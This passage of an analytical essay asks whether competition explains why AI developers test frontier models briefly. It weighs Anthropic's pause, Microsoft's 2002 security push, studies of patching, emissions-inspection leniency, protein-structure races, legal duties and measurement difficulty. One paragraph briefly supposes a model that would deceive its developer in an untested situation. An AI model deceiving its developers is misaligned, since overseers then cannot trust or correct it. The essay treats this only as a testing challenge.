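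On November 30 Anthropic went further and postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company would use the time to protect its models better against theft and to work on alignment, and it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security. Anthropic was pausing alone, at least for a while, although it had argued in February that doing so could make the world less safe.

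Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so investors who objected could quickly sell their shares. The share price instead rose by about 7 percent when the market opened. A single day's price is poor evidence about causes, especially while AI shares in general were moving sharply, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors will always punish a six-week delay. Amodei did describe the delays in launching models as costly, though six weeks may have been short enough for Anthropic to bear the cost. The episode therefore doesn't show what Anthropic would do if safety required a delay of a year.

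Competition may also improve safety, as in Anthropic's idea of a race to the top. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that after a few such conversations, other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is a plausible way for rivals to raise each other's standards, but the account comes from the person who benefits most if people believe it. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei accepted that commercial incentives can also cause a race to the bottom.

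Competitive pressure also can't explain the differences between AI developers, since they all face it. Scale AI found very different violation rates among models competing at the same time, and some developers publish system cards on the day of release while others take weeks.

Supporters of the race explanation can reply that companies trying to catch up face the most pressure. Scale's results are consistent with this, since the model with the 44 percent rate was open-weight, and open-weight models usually trail closed ones. To test this properly, researchers would have to follow the same company as its position changed.

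### Microsoft before and after 2002

In June 2001 an American appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. The following month the Code Red worm infected more than 350,000 computers in less than 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft released Windows XP that October and promoted its security. By December researchers had found a flaw that let an attacker take control of an XP computer over the internet.

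In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told employees to put security before new features whenever the two conflicted. Microsoft stopped most other work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training, reviewed code and looked for flaws. The Security Development Lifecycle, with its bug bar and final review, grew out of this effort. But the effort missed the flaw that let the Blaster worm spread in August 2003. That flaw was also present in Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had delayed for the security work.

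Microsoft's security was poor while it had little competition on the desktop, and it improved without a strong new rival emerging there. This fits the explanations based on cheap repair and on harm to other people better than the race explanation. Customers could hardly leave Windows, and much of the harm from a worm fell on them and on strangers whose networks it clogged.

But competition may still have contributed to Microsoft's weak security. Some of the weak code dated from the 1990s, when Microsoft was still competing for the market, and Anderson argues that companies neglect security while they are becoming dominant. Competition may also have helped improve security later. Microsoft had competitors in web servers, where the free program Apache was more popular, and in September 2001 the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by the worms to consider replacing Microsoft's web server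 with a competitor's product.

### Evidence from other industries

Unlike a history of Microsoft, larger studies can compare many firms. In 2010 Ashish Arora, Chris Forman, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang published *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, a study of how quickly software makers fixed security flaws in their products. They used the fact that several products often contain the same flaw, for example because they share code. Some of the affected makers compete with each other and others sell different kinds of product, so the number of affected rivals varies from flaw to flaw.

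Makers released patches faster when more of their rivals shared the flaw. They also did so when more makers outside their own market shared it, probably because a patch from anyone can reveal the flaw to attackers. Competition improved quality in this setting because customers could see who had fixed the problem. The setting closely resembles AI safety work after release, such as blocking a jailbreak that works on several chatbots. The study can't show how long anyone tested before release. It also grew out of the earlier work linking higher sales to faster patches, so the two should not count as separate confirmations.

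Competition had a worse effect on vehicle inspections. For *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Most drivers want their car to pass, whatever it emits. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Because the state limited what stations could charge, leniency was one of the few ways they could attract business.

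This is much closer to an AI developer choosing an outside evaluator than to one deciding how long to test its own model. Once Illinois requires annual audits, developers could look for a lenient auditor, as the makers of security products Anderson describes did. Competition among auditors would create this danger even if there were only one AI developer.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator, which required factories to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories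 then polluted less. The experiment made all these changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it didn't change the competition among factories.

The study whose setting most resembles a race between AI developers is *Race to the Bottom*, in which Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein examine biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, but a team that takes longer can produce a more accurate one. Researchers deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, with standard quality measures, such as how much detail the data reveal and how well the proposed structure fits data they had set aside.

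Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein would have seemed before anyone had solved its structure. The more promising proteins attracted more teams, and those teams finished sooner and produced lower-quality structures. Racing might explain the lower quality, but promising proteins might also be harder to study. To test this, Hill and Stein looked separately at publicly funded groups whose job was to solve many structures and who had less to gain from publishing first. Among these groups, the link between a protein's promise and lower quality was much weaker.

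AI resembles structural biology in that being first brings prestige, talented people and money, and several teams are often close together. But a biologist who publishes a poor structure doesn't lose customers or face a lawsuit, and another team can improve the structure later. The database also provides an agreed measure of quality, whereas AI testing has nothing as good. The study supports the claim that races can reduce care, but we can't use its results to estimate how much they do so in AI.

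A companion study by Hill and Stein, *Scooped!*, measured what the losing team lost. Its paper was 18 percent less likely to appear in a leading journal and received about 20 percent fewer citations. The loser still got roughly 45 percent of the two teams' total citations, so the race was far from winner-take-all. In a survey, structural biologists expected a larger penalty than the data showed. AI developers could likewise overestimate what they lose by releasing a month later, and shorten tests more than competition justifies.

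### Legal duties

Competition has to explain the difference between software and AI testing better than the rival explanations do, and that difference is narrower than people often assume. Frontier AI developers probably do more adversarial testing than the makers of most phone apps. They compare less well with the most careful software makers, who have clearer rules for blocking a release and a better idea of which changes require new tests.

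Legal duties explain why a toy maker has its toys tested in a laboratory and why a maker of connected medical devices pays for a penetration test. They explain little of the gap between AI and ordinary software, because American law has not required a general security test of either. If law were the main cause, frontier developers, who now have more legal duties than a game studio, should have clearer standards than Microsoft or Google have for their software. Microsoft also adopted its bug bar though no law required it.

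Researchers could use California's $500 million revenue threshold to separate the effect of legal duties from that of competition. Suppose two developers have similar models and the same rivals, but one earns $450 million and the other $550 million. If only the larger one began testing for longer when the law took effect in January 2026, the law would be a better explanation than competition. But very few developers are near the threshold, and the law sets no minimum test, so finding no change would prove little.

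The EU's Cyber Resilience Act should be more useful because it covers thousands of products. Researchers could record how a password manager and a note-taking app were tested before the rules change in December 2027 and again afterwards. Both types of app have many competitors, but the law treats only the password manager as "important". If the password manager's testing improved more, that would suggest the law was the cause. Makers would have to start keeping comparable records soon.

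### Ease of repair

The makers of a browser and of a chatbot on the developer's servers can both send out a change within a day, so ease of repair can't explain much of the difference between the two products. It does help explain differences between AI models. In July 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would delay its first open-weight model in years for more safety tests, explaining that nobody can take back a model's weights after publishing them. The company released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5. Rivals were releasing strong open-weight models that summer, so weaker competition is an unlikely reason for the delay.

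Scale's comparison seems to point the other way, since the leading open-weight model did much worse than the closed ones. If the ability to fix a model after release were all that mattered, its developer should have been the most careful of the six. But the companies that make these models may also differ in money, skill, the laws they face or concern about misuse. A fairer test would compare hosted and open-weight models from the same company. OpenAI and Google make both, and could publish how many hours they spent testing each and how many serious faults they found before and after release.

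Older video games would provide a similar comparison without AI. In the 1990s a studio could not fix a game after selling it on a cartridge, while today it can send a large update on release day. Studios had strong competitors and a Christmas deadline in both periods. If their records show that testing before release became shorter or less thorough when consoles went online, the ability to fix games easily after release would be a likely cause. Games also became larger and studios' tools improved, so researchers would need to compare similar games on consoles with and without updates.

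### Immature measurement

AI developers may lack clear release rules because nobody knows how to measure the risks those rules would address. Anthropic's experience with biology supports this. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to show that the risk is low. But a high score doesn't show that a model would help an amateur make a weapon. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

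Anthropic's threshold for AI research has the same problem. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the rate of progress. The company's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, as Zinner recounts. AI progress is too vague for any reasonable measurement to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

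Evaluators that don't sell models also struggle to measure them. METR, for example, could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and commercial haste can't explain why, because METR has no product to launch. Measurement difficulty is therefore a strong explanation for the lack of clear pass marks in AI. It is a weaker explanation for short testing periods, because a company that doesn't understand its results has a reason to keep testing.

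Sometimes a company's own safety timetable causes the hurry. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a full set of evaluations every three months. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. One round had finished three days late because staff were still trying to get the best performance from the model.

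Poor measurement can also increase the effect of competition. If a test has a clear pass mark, a manager who wants to launch must either wait for a pass or openly break the rule, but an ambiguous result lets the manager choose the favourable interpretation. Anthropic says it has taken the cautious option in such cases and added safeguards, but outsiders cannot check how every company handles them.

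A company could separate the two explanations by comparing fields where measurement is more and less advanced. Testers can tell fairly clearly whether a model can break into a test computer, but it is much harder to tell whether it would deceive its developer in a situation nobody has tried. The same rivals and launch date affect both tests. If the company stops both while testers are still finding serious problems, the deadline is probably to blame. If it finishes the first test and sets a clear limit for it but can't do the same for the second, immature measurement is the better explanation. The most useful record would be the number of new serious faults testers found each day. A ten-day test that found nothing new after the fourth day wasn't obviously too short, but one that found two new faults on each of the last three days probably was.

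### Harm to other people

Makers can neglect harm to people who aren't their customers, as happened with cheap internet cameras in 2016. Malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers, many of them by trying factory passwords. The owners often noticed nothing because their cameras still worked. The attackers used the devices to flood other people's computers with traffic, and in October they made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. Testing for factory passwords is quick, but a camera maker would have paid for the test while strangers received most of the benefit. Price competition probably discouraged testing even more, since buyers could compare the cameras' prices but not their security.

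AI developers could neglect harm to strangers for the same reason, but the general pattern of their testing is evidence against this. OpenAI and Anthropic devote much of their published testing to biological weapons and cyberattacks, whose victims would mostly be strangers, and they started before any law required it. Fear for their reputation, expected regulation and their staff's beliefs may all have contributed. They may still test less than the public would want, as the stopping-time formula predicts for a maker that doesn't pay for all the harm.

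Researchers could examine this inside a single company by sorting known faults according to who they harm, then comparing how long the company spent looking for each kind and how quickly it fixed them. Suppose a developer takes two days to fix a fault that loses customers' files, but 30 days to fix an equally serious one that helps users attack other people's networks. Competition for customers could produce this difference, but so could a monopolist that doesn't care about strangers. A change in the law would help to separate the two explanations. If a court made developers pay for such attacks and the 30 days fell to five while competition stayed the same, the earlier delay was mostly because developers didn't have to pay for the harm.

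### When a rival launches unexpectedly

The most direct way to measure the effect of competition would be to look at tests already under way when a rival released a strong model without warning. The release would change the pressure to launch but would not immediately change the law, the cost of repairs, the available measurements or who suffers from a failure. If tests normally last 20 working days but last only 14 when a surprise release interrupts them, the release would seem to have shortened testing by six days.

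Researchers would still have to allow for other simultaneous changes, such as a new tool that made testing faster everywhere. They could look at the same company's products in a market that the launch didn't affect. If tests of those products also shortened from 20 days to 18, the tool could account for two of the six days, and the rival probably caused the other four. A study would need many such cases, because one team might have finished early for reasons of its own.

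Such a study would require the planned and actual length of each test, and companies seldom publish either. It would also need a record of faults that the shortened tests missed, since four lost days matter little if the testers had already stopped finding faults. METR employees inside Anthropic and Apollo employees inside OpenAI may be able to see launch plans and test records that outsiders can't. With the companies' permission, they could publish the difference in days between planned and actual test lengths without revealing anything about how the models work.
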